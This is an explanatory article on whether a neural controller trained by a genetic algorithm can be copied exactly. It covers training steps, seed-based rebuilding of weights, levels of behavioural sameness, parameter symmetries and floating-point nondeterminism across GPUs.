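# Can a trained AI controller be copied exactly? Genetic algorithms, training history and hardware variation

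## How a genetic algorithm trains a controller

A genetic algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, favours the better ones and varies them at random to make the next generation. Engineers can use it to train a controller, which is the program, network or circuit that turns a machine's sensor readings into actions. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in the 1950s that intelligent machines might be too difficult to design by hand and that mutation and selective reproduction could produce them instead. The first experiments that evolved behaviour in autonomous robots came in the early 1990s.

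People often say that a controller trained this way cannot be cloned because every copy comes out different. They may mean that nobody can duplicate the stored result, that a second training run would give a different result, or that the same stored result behaves differently on another chip or in another robot. Whether they are right depends on which they mean, and explaining why requires knowing how the algorithm changes its numbers and when it stops changing them.

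### Sensor readings in, actions out

Floreano and Keller describe a robot with two wheels and eight distance sensors. Each sensor feeds an input neuron, the input neurons connect to two output neurons, and each output neuron sets the speed and direction of one wheel. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. If the weight between a front-left sensor and the left wheel is large and positive, a wall on that side speeds up the left wheel, and the robot turns right, away from the wall. With a large negative weight, the same robot with the same wiring turns into the wall. The weights hold everything the network has learned, and once the network's layout is set, they determine how it turns sensor readings into actions.

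Other controllers have different inputs and outputs. Valsalam, Hiller and colleagues built a four-legged robot for *Constructing Controllers for Physical Multilegged Robots using the ENSO Neuroevolution Approach*. Its controller receives the angles of the legs and outputs the speeds at which the motors should turn them. *Genetic Reinforcement Learning for Neurocontrol Problems* (Whitley, Dominic and colleagues, 1993) trained a network of 35 weights to balance a pole on a simulated cart. The network received the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole, and it pushed the cart left or right 50 times a second. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) evolved much larger networks, with more than four million weights, that played Atari video games from the picture on the screen.

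### The steps of the search

The search begins with a population of randomly weighted controllers, most of them useless. Whitley and colleagues set each starting weight between −2.5 and 2.5.

In the fitness test that follows, each candidate controls the robot, or a simulation of it, for a while and receives a score. The two-wheeled robot was scored on how efficiently it moved through a looping maze. The score applies to the whole list of weights, so it doesn't show which weight caused a crash.

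The algorithm then selects the parents. In Atari runs by Such and colleagues, each generation had about a thousand candidates, and only the best 20 became parents. Other versions also let weaker candidates become parents, but with a lower probability.

Crossover builds a child from two parents by cutting both lists of weights at the same place and joining the front of one to the back of the other. Whitley and colleagues allowed cuts only between weights, so no weight was split. A known problem with crossover in neural networks is that two good networks may do the same job with their hidden neurons in swapped roles, and their child can end up with one role filled twice and the other not at all. Such and colleagues left out crossover for simplicity.

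Mutation changes a copy at random. Such and colleagues added a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.002 in the Atari runs. Whitley and colleagues added a random number between -10 and 10. In the robot experiments of *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, each weight was eight bits long, and each bit of a child had a 2% chance of flipping for the first thousand generations and a 1% chance after that.

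Most versions also use elitism, which means that the best candidate passes into the next generation unchanged. In *Indirect genetic effects allow escape from the inefficient equilibrium* the ten best of 20 candidates stayed on alongside ten mutants. Such and colleagues reserved one place for "an unmodified copy of the best individual", and they took some trouble over who got it. Scores in Atari games vary with the random start of each game, so they tested the ten leading candidates on 30 more games each before naming the elite. (An exact copy can get a different score on a second test, then, without a single weight having changed.)

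In theory, a genetic algorithm benefits from making exact copies as well as imperfect ones. In *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, Rudolph studied the textbook version of the algorithm, which works on strings of bits and has no elitism, a rule that always keeps a copy of the best string found so far. He proved that this version never settles on the best possible solution, however long it runs. Mutation has some chance of destroying the best string in every generation, so the search keeps finding that string and losing it again. With elitism, the probability of holding the optimum tends to one. The proof concerns the limit of infinite time, so it doesn't guarantee that a run of practical length will find the optimum.

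The cycle then repeats. Most of the two-wheeled robots, evolved in populations of 80, drove without collisions in under 100 generations. The Atari runs lasted 348 to 1,834 generations.

### One generation by hand

A toy example makes it possible to follow every number. Take a robot with one distance sensor on the left and one on the right, each of which reads 1 when a wall is near and 0 when it is not. Three weights set the steering:

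steering = w₁ × left reading + w₂ × right reading + w₃

A positive result turns the robot right and a negative one turns it left. A good controller turns away from walls and goes straight on open floor. For the fitness, take the steering with a wall on the left, subtract the steering with a wall on the right, and subtract the size of any drift on open floor. That works out at w₁ − w₂ − |w₃|. (A real experiment would let the robot drive and measure what happened.)

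The random starting population has four members:

| Candidate | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

With a wall on its left, A steers 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, a sharp right turn. With a wall on its right, it steers −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, a slight left turn. On open floor, it drifts right at 0.2. B and D steer towards walls. Selection discards them and keeps A and C as parents.

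Now the algorithm fills four places. In the table below, bold type marks the numbers that mutation has altered.

| New candidate | How it arises | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elitism: A unchanged | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | Crossover: w₁ from A, the rest from C | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Crossover: w₁ and w₂ from C, w₃ from A; then mutation of w₃ by −0.15 | 0.2 | −0.8 | **0.05** | 0.95 |
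| 4 | Copy of A; then mutation of every weight | **0.5** | **−0.1** | **0.3** | 0.3 |

Eight of the twelve numbers are exact copies from the old generation and four are new. Candidate 2 is a new controller even though all its numbers are exact copies. Candidate 4 is worse than its parent, which is common, and the next round of selection will probably remove it.

The errors in those four numbers were introduced by design. A computer can easily copy a number exactly, but the program used random numbers to add errors because the search would otherwise stall. With exact copying alone, the population would soon consist of four copies of A, with fitness stuck at 0.7. Crossover between A and C could raise that to 1.2, with the weights 0.6, −0.8 and 0.2, but no higher, because crossover only reshuffles numbers that are already present.

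Suppose the engineer ends the search here and picks candidate 3, which is a list of three numbers. When she loads 0.2, −0.8 and 0.05 into a second robot, it receives those same values. The search deliberately makes imperfect copies to look for a controller, but this mutation happens only in the training loop, which is no longer running.

Gradient descent, the more usual way to train a neural network, works on one set of weights. It calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, then moves all the weights a small step that way. A genetic algorithm tries random changes and needs only the score. Both methods produce a list of weights. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) compares the two methods on the same network for a pole-balancing task, changing only the training mechanism.

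### Seeds

A program normally takes the random numbers for these changes from a generator, a procedure that calculates a long, irregular sequence from a starting number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence every time.

Such and colleagues used this to save memory. Instead of storing four million weights for each candidate, they stored the seed behind its random starting weights and one further seed for each mutation in its line of descent. Each step of that descent follows the rule

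θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + σ ε(τₙ)

where θ is the list of weights, σ is the size of the mutation, and ε(τₙ) is the list of random numbers that the seed τₙ yields. Anyone who holds the seeds can replay the mutations in order and arrive at the same weights. A network of more than four million weights shrank to some thousands of bytes, roughly a 10,000-fold saving. The method cannot compress a network that some other procedure trained, because such a network has no list of mutations to replay. But where the list exists, even the deliberate copying errors are reproducible.

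### Genotype, phenotype and the place of the test

The terms genotype and phenotype also come from biology. A candidate's genotype is its stored description, such as a string of bits or a list of weights. Its phenotype is the working system that results when the genotype is put on particular hardware. In the toy example, the genotype is three numbers, and the phenotype is a robot that veers away from walls, including its particular motors and sensors and any faults in them.

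Mutation and crossover act on the genotype, while the fitness test measures a phenotype, so it matters where the test takes place. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved on a real reconfigurable chip, and uses "intrinsic" for evolution in which each candidate runs on physical hardware. Extrinsic evolution tests the candidates in simulation.

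Valsalam and colleagues evolved their controllers in simulation and moved only the final one to a real robot. They did this because thousands of tests on a real robot take a long time and wear it out, and a randomly varied controller may send signals to the motors that damage the robot. The drawback is that friction and the behaviour of motors are hard to simulate accurately. Many experimenters have evolved controllers on real robots even though it is slower, and Floreano and Keller report one such experiment that ran for 200 generations.

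A controller evolved on a physical robot adapts to that robot's hardware. The two-wheeled robots settled at about half their top speed because their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, and a faster robot could not detect a wall in time. They also came to drive with the better-equipped side in front, though the fitness score did not specify a direction. Every robot of that model shares these features, so a genotype copied to another one would operate under the same constraints. But a worn wheel or a sensor that reads slightly high is specific to one unit, and if the test always uses that unit, selection can favour weights that suit the defect.

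### Why stored numbers survive a change of chip

A file copied from one computer to another arrives with the same bits, even though no two chips are physically identical. This is possible because of the digital abstraction, in which circuits treat one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, so small physical differences do not change the result.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) gives the voltage rules for one simple device, an inverter. A device must output at most 0.5 volts to send a 0, but it must read any input up to 1 volt as a 0. It must output at least 3.5 volts to send a 1, and it must read any input of 3 volts or more as a 1. Voltages between 1 and 3 volts fall in a forbidden zone, where the rules guarantee nothing.

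Two chips of the same design might put out different voltages for a 0, such as 0.2 and 0.4 volts, because of a small difference in manufacture. If electrical noise adds 0.3 volts on the way, the signals arrive at 0.5 and 0.7 volts. Both are below 1 volt, so both receivers read a 0. Each receiver then sends out a fresh signal that meets the stricter limits for outputs, so the deviation does not grow from stage to stage.

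In an analogue circuit, where the voltage itself represents the number, 0.2 and 0.4 would be two different weights. The receiving circuit could not distinguish a slightly corrupted value from a different value sent correctly, and errors would add up from one circuit to the next.

Those margins protect a weight stored as bits as long as the circuits around it follow digital design rules. Human designers make sure they do, but an evolutionary search that configures a chip directly can produce circuits that break the rules. Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, used the chip's logic gates as analogue components.

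## What it means for a copy to be identical

A parameter copy is a duplicate of a controller's weight file in which every bit matches the original. A computer can check this by comparing the two files. But when people say that a copied controller is or isn't identical, they usually mean its behaviour, and two controllers can behave alike in stricter or looser senses.

### Four levels of sameness

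Two controllers are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. For controllers with memory, an input is a whole sequence of readings from the same starting state. Fidelity, a looser measure, is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the two controllers give the same output. Equal task performance is looser still and requires only that both get the same score, such as the same share of correct decisions.

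This way of dividing up behaviour comes from Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, who were classifying attempts to steal a model. Their thief can send inputs to somebody else's model and read the outputs. He may want a model that does the job well, which they call accuracy, or one that gives the same answers as the victim, mistakes included, which they call fidelity:

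fidelity = probability that copy(x) = original(x), for x drawn from distribution D

Accuracy and fidelity conflict when the original makes mistakes, because correcting a mistake makes the copy more accurate but less faithful to the original. Functional equivalence is the limiting case, in which fidelity is 100% for any distribution of inputs.

A fidelity figure means little unless the test inputs are described. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, networks trained on the same data agreed on about 93% of ordinary test images but only about 60% of random-noise images. If the controller outputs a motor speed, the tester also has to decide how close two speeds must be to count as the same.

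A controller's outputs also affect its later inputs, which complicates the comparison. The pole-balancing network pushes its cart left or right 50 times a second, so a copy with 99% fidelity would push the opposite way from the original about once every two seconds. After the first such push, the two carts move differently and the copy starts to receive readings that the original might never have received, so the 99% figure may no longer apply.

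A parameter copy is functionally equivalent to the original only if the machine running it executes it identically, and even digital chips can differ in how they round. Functional equivalence guarantees full fidelity, and full fidelity on a set of inputs guarantees the same accuracy on that set. Partial fidelity limits the difference in accuracy. If two controllers agree on 97% of the inputs in a set, their accuracies on the whole set differ by at most three percentage points.

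These implications hold in only one direction. Functionally equivalent controllers can have different stored weights, and controllers that give the same output for every reading in one maze may give different outputs in another. Two controllers can also perform equally well without being identical in any of the other three senses.

### Same score, different controllers

Two controllers can be equally accurate and agree on most readings but still disagree at every wall. Suppose a controller only has to decide whether there is a wall ahead, and 5 of every 100 readings come from a wall. Controller X ignores its sensors and always answers no, so it is right 95 times out of 100 but drives into every wall. Controller Y answers yes at all five walls and at five patches of open floor, so it is also right 95 times, but it never hits anything. The two controllers agree on the 90 readings where Y also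 answers no.

90% is the least that two such controllers can agree. On a yes-or-no question, they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. Let b be the share of inputs on which both are wrong. Each is wrong on 5%, so exactly one of them is wrong on 2 × (0.05 − b), and

agreement = 1 − 2 × (0.05 − b) = 0.90 + 2b

The two controllers agree on 90% of inputs if they are never wrong on the same input (b = 0), and on 100% if they are wrong on exactly the same inputs (b = 0.05). With more than two possible outputs, the range is still 90% to 100%, although two controllers that are both wrong may give different answers.

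If two controllers each make the right choice between two actions 95% of the time, and their mistakes are statistically independent, they would agree in 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of cases. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* applies the same calculation to two people who sort items into two categories and both use the same category 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, which makes a raw agreement figure very hard to interpret.

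*Beyond accuracy* (2020), a comparison of image-recognition networks with human observers, corrects for this with a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) interprets κ for two classifiers with equal accuracy. If the second classifier copies some of the first one's responses and answers independently the rest of the time, κ is the share it copies. When two controllers that are each 95% accurate agree on 96% of inputs, κ is (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, which corresponds to copying only about 58% of responses.

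The difference matters in practice. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that when several medical models perform equally well, the prediction for some patients depends on which random seed produced the hospital's model. Companies call a similar problem "churn". *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that a new model whose predictions change without becoming more accurate can needlessly disrupt the systems built around the old one.

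### Different numbers, same controller

Two controllers can also have quite different weights and behave identically. For example, a network might have two wall sensors, two hidden units and one steering output, where a positive output turns the robot right. Each hidden unit multiplies the sensor readings by its incoming weights and adds the products. If the sum is negative, the unit replaces it with zero (a rule called ReLU). It then multiplies this value by its outgoing weight and passes it to the steering output.

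| Hidden unit | Weight from left sensor | Weight from right sensor | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Q | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

With a wall on the left, P contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Q contributes nothing, so the robot turns right. With a wall on the right, P contributes nothing and Q contributes 0.9 × −0.6 = −0.54, so it turns left.

A file that lists P first contains 0.5, −0.2, 0.8, −0.3, 0.9, −0.6. A file that lists Q first contains −0.3, 0.9, −0.6, 0.5, −0.2, 0.8. The two files differ in all six positions, but they produce the same steering, because the output adds up the contributions and the order of a sum doesn't matter. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general form:

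Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ) = Σ aₚ₍ⱼ₎ σ(wₚ₍ⱼ₎ · x + bₚ₍ⱼ₎)

Here x is the input, wⱼ and aⱼ are the incoming and outgoing weights of hidden unit j, bⱼ is a constant that the unit adds, σ is an activation function such as ReLU, and p is any reordering of the units.

With ten hidden units, any of the ten can come first in the file, any of the remaining nine can come second, and so on, which makes 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. The network computes the same function in every order. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) explains that the numbers for separate layers multiply. Two hidden layers of ten units each therefore have about 13 trillion orders. Such and colleagues evolved a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each to make a simulated humanoid walk. The number of orders for that network has more than a thousand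 digits.

ReLU networks allow rescaling as well. Double P's incoming weights to 1.0 and −0.4, halve its outgoing weight to 0.4, and its contribution at a left-hand wall is still 0.4. Any positive factor works. Deng and colleagues prove that reordering and rescaling are the only changes in a broad mathematical class that preserve the function of every such network, though a particular network may have other equivalents. (All this assumes exact arithmetic. A computer that rounds as it goes may get a slightly different last digit when it adds in a different order.)

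So two controllers may behave the same even if their weight files have no number in common, but it can be hard to show that they do. Jagielski and colleagues prove that testing two networks for functional equivalence is NP-hard in general, even for someone who has both sets of weights, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. They construct two networks that differ only on inputs that solve a puzzle in which some of the numbers in a list must add up to exactly a given total. Finding out whether the networks ever differ is then as hard as finding out whether the puzzle has a solution.

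Random testing has a similar limit. If two controllers agree on 1,000 randomly drawn inputs, an engineer can be about 95% confident that their fidelity on the distribution those inputs came from is above 99.7%, but she can't conclude that they are equivalent.

Jagielski and colleagues also call an exact copy "fundamentally impossible" for many kinds of network. They mean impossible for a thief who sees only inputs and outputs, which are the same whether the file lists P first or Q first. The owner has the file and can copy it, so the quote doesn't support the popular claim that trained controllers can't be cloned.

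### The argument from a unique history

Why would anyone think that the owner can't do this? One argument begins with the way the controller came about:

1. A genetic algorithm produces a controller through a long series of chance events.
2. That series will almost certainly never happen again.
3. If the history of a thing cannot happen again, nobody can duplicate the thing.
4. So nobody can duplicate the controller.

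The first premise is true. The second is true of most runs if nobody controls the random numbers. The third, which people seldom state, is false.

A second training run may well give a different controller, but an engineer can copy the first one without training anything. A shuffled pack of cards is similar. It has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so no one could hope to get the same order again by shuffling, but anyone can copy it in a few minutes by writing down the order and arranging a second pack to match.

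The second pack has a different history from the first, since nobody shuffled it. A copied controller differs from the original in the same way, but that difference doesn't affect how the robot drives.

### Rebuilding a controller from its history

An ordinary file copy is enough to refute the argument that a controller's training history prevents exact copying. The seed method of Such and colleagues is the strongest counterexample because it uses that history to make the copy.

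In their program, the first seed on a controller's list fixes its starting weights, and a child gets its parent's list plus one new seed for its own mutation. An elite passes into the next generation without a mutation, so its list stays the same. And since they left out crossover, each controller has a single line of descent. (With crossover, the record would also have to identify both parents and the place of the cut.)

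They generated a large table of random numbers in advance, and each seed is a 28-bit number that gives a position in that table. Here is a miniature version. Suppose the table contains these ten numbers:

0.3, −0.7, 1.1, −0.2, 0.5, −1.4, 0.8, 0.1, −0.6, 0.9

The controller has three weights, so for each seed the program reads three numbers in a row, beginning at the seed's position. The program multiplies each mutation by 0.1 before adding it. The stored controller is the list 5, 2, 8.

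| Step | Seed | Numbers from the table | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 5 | 0.5, −1.4, 0.8 | 0.5 | −1.4 | 0.8 |
| First mutation | 2 | −0.7, 1.1, −0.2 | 0.43 | −1.29 | 0.78 |
| Second mutation | 8 | 0.1, −0.6, 0.9 | 0.44 | −1.35 | 0.87 |

Anyone with the table, the list and the rule arrives at 0.44, −1.35 and 0.87.

This saves no space for a network with three weights, but the list of seeds grows with the number of mutations, not the size of the network. A controller produced by 500 mutations needs 501 seeds, or about 1,750 bytes. Storing four million weights at four bytes each takes 16 million bytes, so the saving is roughly 10,000-fold. Such and colleagues add that the seeds could be shorter still, since a seed only has to distinguish a child from its siblings, so ten bits would be enough for a parent with at most 1,000 children.

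Uber's patent on the method, *Scalable parameter encoding of artificial neural networks obtained via an evolutionary process*, describes one machine sending only the seeds to another, which uses them to rebuild the same list of weights.

For the rebuild to be exact, several things besides the seeds have to stay fixed:

- **The random numbers.** Both machines need the same table, or the same generator.
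- **The starting rule.** Such and colleagues scaled the starting weights by the number of connections into each neuron, and a different rule would turn the same seed into different weights.
- **The size of each mutation.** If the second machine multiplied by 0.2 in the example above, it would get 0.38, −1.30 and 0.94. In the humanoid runs the mutation size began at 0.00224 and came down to 0.001 after 1,000 generations. The seeds don't record that schedule, so it has to travel with them.
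- **The layout of the network.** The second machine must know which connection each number belongs to.
- **The order and precision of the arithmetic.** Computers round after each addition, so the same mutations in a different order can give slightly different weights.

Even an exact copy of the weights may not reproduce the whole controller. In the humanoid runs, the program subtracted an average from every sensor reading and divided the result by a standard deviation before passing it to the network. It had computed both figures from 10,000 random controllers. Someone who rebuilt the weights perfectly but left out this adjustment would have a parameter copy of the network, but the controller would behave differently. An ordinary file copy can have the same problem if the file holds only the weights.

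The rebuild, however, applies only the mutations along one line of descent, which selection has already picked out, so nobody has to repeat the fitness tests or recreate the rest of the population. The seeds would work even if the robot used in the original tests no longer existed.

Repeating a whole run is harder, because the tests and the selection must also come out the same. It is possible when everything happens inside a computer and all the random numbers come from known seeds. In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026), researchers evolved populations without saving detailed histories, then reran three of them with the same seeds. They report that they "perfectly reproduced them", this time with full records.

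Experimenters can't always control every source of chance. *Habitats* (2026) describes an evolutionary system that uses Google's Gemini language model to rewrite candidate reward functions, the rules that score an agent's behaviour. The experimenters fixed the seeds of their own program but gave none to Gemini, so they can't guarantee that a complete run would repeat exactly. Premise 2 is true again here, but the conclusion still doesn't follow, because the experimenters can save the results of the run and copy them.

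Seeds can also stand in for random changes to much larger models. *DART-ES* (2026) uses them to fine-tune language models with evolution strategies, which are related to the genetic algorithm and combine many random changes into one update, giving more weight to those that scored well. The program keeps a seed for each change, along with the score that determines how much the change counts.

### The argument from hardware

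The other argument against cloning allows that anyone can copy the genotype. It concerns the phenotype:

1. What a controller does depends on certain physical properties of the unit that runs it. (A unit is one manufactured chip, device or robot of a given model.)
2. The genotype does not record those properties.
3. The properties differ from unit to unit by enough to change what the controller does.
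4. So the same genotype will behave differently in different units.

This argument is valid, so if its premises are true, its conclusion must be too. It challenges the inference from a parameter copy to functional equivalence, which holds only if the second machine executes the weights identically. The premises have to be tested for each kind of hardware because they may be true of some kinds and not others. The first premise is mostly false for ordinary digital chips because of the digital abstraction, but it is much more plausible for an analogue circuit like Thompson's. Robots' wheels and sensors certainly vary, but measurements are needed to determine whether they vary enough for the third premise to be true.

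This argument would also apply to a hand-written program running on the same uneven hardware, so it doesn't depend on the use of genetic algorithms. The training method can change how strongly the first premise applies, because evolution on a single physical unit can fit the weights to that unit's defects. Evolution in simulation can't do this, though it can favour weights that depend on the simulator's peculiarities.

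Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls the extreme case "mortal computation". The learned parameters are "only useful for that specific hardware instance" (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*), so the computation is lost when the hardware fails. Ordinary software is immortal in this sense. Kleiner explains the difference using the instruction set, which specifies the basic operations that a type of processor must carry out. Chips that differ in size, speed and internal design can run the same program if they all implement the operations it is built from. Kleiner defines a computation as immortal if it consists entirely of such reference operations, and as mortal otherwise.

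He also points out that Hinton's idea has two readings. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that an outside programmer doesn't fully know, because nobody has recorded the unit's odd connections and responses. The obstacle to copying is then premise 2, and an engineer could in principle remove that obstacle by measuring those properties and storing them with the weights. On the second, the computation uses physical properties that no ordinary program captures, so adding measurements to the file might never be enough.

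## The same weights on different digital chips

Manufacturing variation makes the transistors on two chips of the same design differ slightly in size, switching speed and how much current they leak. These differences don't change what a controller does on a working digital chip, so the argument from hardware fails there. The same weights can still give different results on two *types* of chip, because differences in the chips' design and software can make them round numbers differently.

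### Physical differences become speed and power

The digital abstraction hides small differences in voltage because it leaves a noise margin, the amount of stray voltage a signal can pick up before the next circuit might misread it. (For a 0 in MIT OpenCourseWare's inverter, the margin is 0.5 volts.)

Timing also has a margin. A chip stores results only when its clock ticks, at regular intervals. Between ticks, a wire that will end up at 1 may briefly be at 0 without affecting the result. Suppose the slowest path through a circuit takes 0.8 nanoseconds on one unit and 0.9 on another. If the clock ticks every nanosecond, both units settle in time and store the same bits, but if it ticks every 0.85 nanoseconds, the second unit could store a wrong bit. Manufacturers test for this and sell slower units with a lower clock speed. A unit with leaky transistors draws more power but calculates the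 same values.

A chip's speed can still affect a robot. The pole-balancing controller pushes its cart 50 times a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each decision. If one chip needs 3 milliseconds and another needs 4, a program with a fixed time step waits for the next 20-millisecond mark on both, so the pushes come at the same moments. If the program runs as fast as it can, the faster chip reads the sensors more often and the two carts may move differently.

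### The order of a sum

Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. Single precision, or FP32, uses 32 bits and keeps about seven decimal digits. The machine rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the answer:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 0.1 = 0.1

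100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 0.1) = 0

Near 100,000,000, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so adding 0.1 to −100,000,000 gives −100,000,000 again. Any correctly working chip that follows the standard for floating-point arithmetic will give 0.1 for the first line (to single precision) and 0 for the second.

Large language models often run in a coarser format called BF16, which uses 16 bits and keeps only two or three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart, so adding a small number to 1.0 has no effect unless it exceeds half that gap, or about 0.0039. Adding the two small numbers to 1.0 one at a time therefore leaves 1.0. Adding them to each other first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078.

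This happens constantly on a graphics processor, or GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models. A GPU often splits a long sum among many cores working at once. One core adding all three numbers above, starting with 1.0, gets 1.0, but if a second core adds the two small numbers together before they are combined with the 1.0, the total is 1.0078. A language model computes an enormous number of such sums for every word, and each layer passes its rounded results to the next.

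### Batches

According to Yuan and colleagues, the scheduling of parallel threads determines how the GPU splits the sum. If that were the only factor, an engineer couldn't rely on a chip to repeat even its own results.

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab disputed this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Its test multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on one GPU, and every repetition gave the same bits. In some GPU operations, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first, but a language model doesn't normally use those operations when it produces text.

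The company traced the variation to batches instead. A server groups requests from several users into a batch and processes them together. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several of them. The order of addition in one user's request therefore depends on how many other people are using the server. The server would give the same outputs again if it received the same requests in the same batches, but a single user can't see or control the batches.

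### From a last digit to a different word

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The program can then choose a token at random according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. The second method, called greedy decoding or temperature zero, removes chance from the choice.

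Thinking Machines Lab gave a model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, in a sentence about where Feynman was born, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After a split like this, the texts keep diverging because the model takes its own earlier words as input.

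Rounding can make two runs choose different tokens only where two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, at the same place in the same text, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the two most likely tokens at 2.6 million positions. The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, expressed in nats. At a typical position it was at least 4 nats, so the top token was more than 50 times as likely as the second and no rounding error would change the choice. But about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1 nats, where the top token is at most about 10% more likely. For small gaps, the share of positions with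 a gap smaller than *x* was roughly proportional to *x*.

They also measured how far the gap moved when the same model ran on a different type of GPU. In BF16 the typical shift was 0.063 nats. A shift changes the token only if it is larger than the gap and goes in the right direction, so the chance of a change at one position is roughly

p = ½ × (share of positions with a gap smaller than the shift)

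and the chance that a text of L tokens diverges somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If the constant of proportionality is 0.1, a round figure within the range Cooper and colleagues report, the share is 0.0063 and p is about 0.003. The two chips would then choose the same token 99.7% of the time, but 61% of 300-token texts and 96% of 1,000-token texts would diverge. Across their experiments, Cooper and colleagues' full version of this calculation typically overestimated the measured rate by a factor of about 1.5, which is close enough to suggest that they have the mechanism right.

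### One type of chip against another

Cooper and colleagues ran three language models on three types of Nvidia GPU (the A100, L40S and H100) with greedy decoding and the same weights, prompts and software versions. The generated text differed between at least two of the GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the set of test problems.

They identify two causes. Nvidia's software has many versions of each operation, which add numbers in different orders, and it picks one to suit the chip. The GPUs also have special circuits, called tensor cores, for multiplying tables of numbers. Nvidia doesn't document how these circuits round, and the rounding changes from one generation to the next.

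Yuan and colleagues tested four models in 12 set-ups, varying the GPU type (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The worst case was a small reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before it answers. When it ran in BF16 on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. With so few problems, though, each answer is worth 3.3 points. On a larger set, more than 90% of the same model's texts diverged somewhere, but most of those still got the same mark, and its accuracy varied by about one point.

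Some apparent differences between chips come from different inputs. One of the models Cooper and colleagues tested inserts the current date into its instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, the GPUs received different inputs, which looked like a hardware difference on up to 37.6% of prompts until the researchers set a fixed date.

For cloning, the important comparison is between two units of the same type. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared 15 healthy nodes from a cloud provider, each a server with several AI chips. They used a compiler that fixes the order of every instruction, and all 15 nodes gave exactly the same results for the same computation. Fifteen is a small sample, but the provider relies on this consistency across its whole fleet. It tests each node by training a small language model on it and comparing the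 outputs with a stored answer, and it fails any node whose outputs differ. Healthy nodes would fail this test if ordinary manufacturing differences changed the results.

So the third premise of the argument from hardware, that units differ enough to change the behaviour, is false for healthy digital chips of one type running the same program. Behaviour can change between types, but those differences come from a design that thousands of units share, and an engineer can work out what they are. Cooper and colleagues mention a 2026 system called Hawkeye that reproduces the tensor-core arithmetic of three Nvidia generations on an ordinary processor, though about ten times slower.

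### Making the results match

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy was to rewrite the three operations in a language model that involve long sums, so that the order of addition stays the same whatever the batch size. The hardest to rewrite was attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. If the software divides the work evenly among the available cores, one for each group, it might split 1,000 items into four groups of 250 one time and five groups of 200 another time. The new version fixes the group size. At 256, for example, the 1,000 items form three groups of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

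With these operations in place, all 1,000 texts about Feynman came out identical, but the software ran more slowly. A smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some improvement. The company had not tried hard to optimise the deterministic software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work to add deterministic operation to SGLang, another widely used program for running language models.

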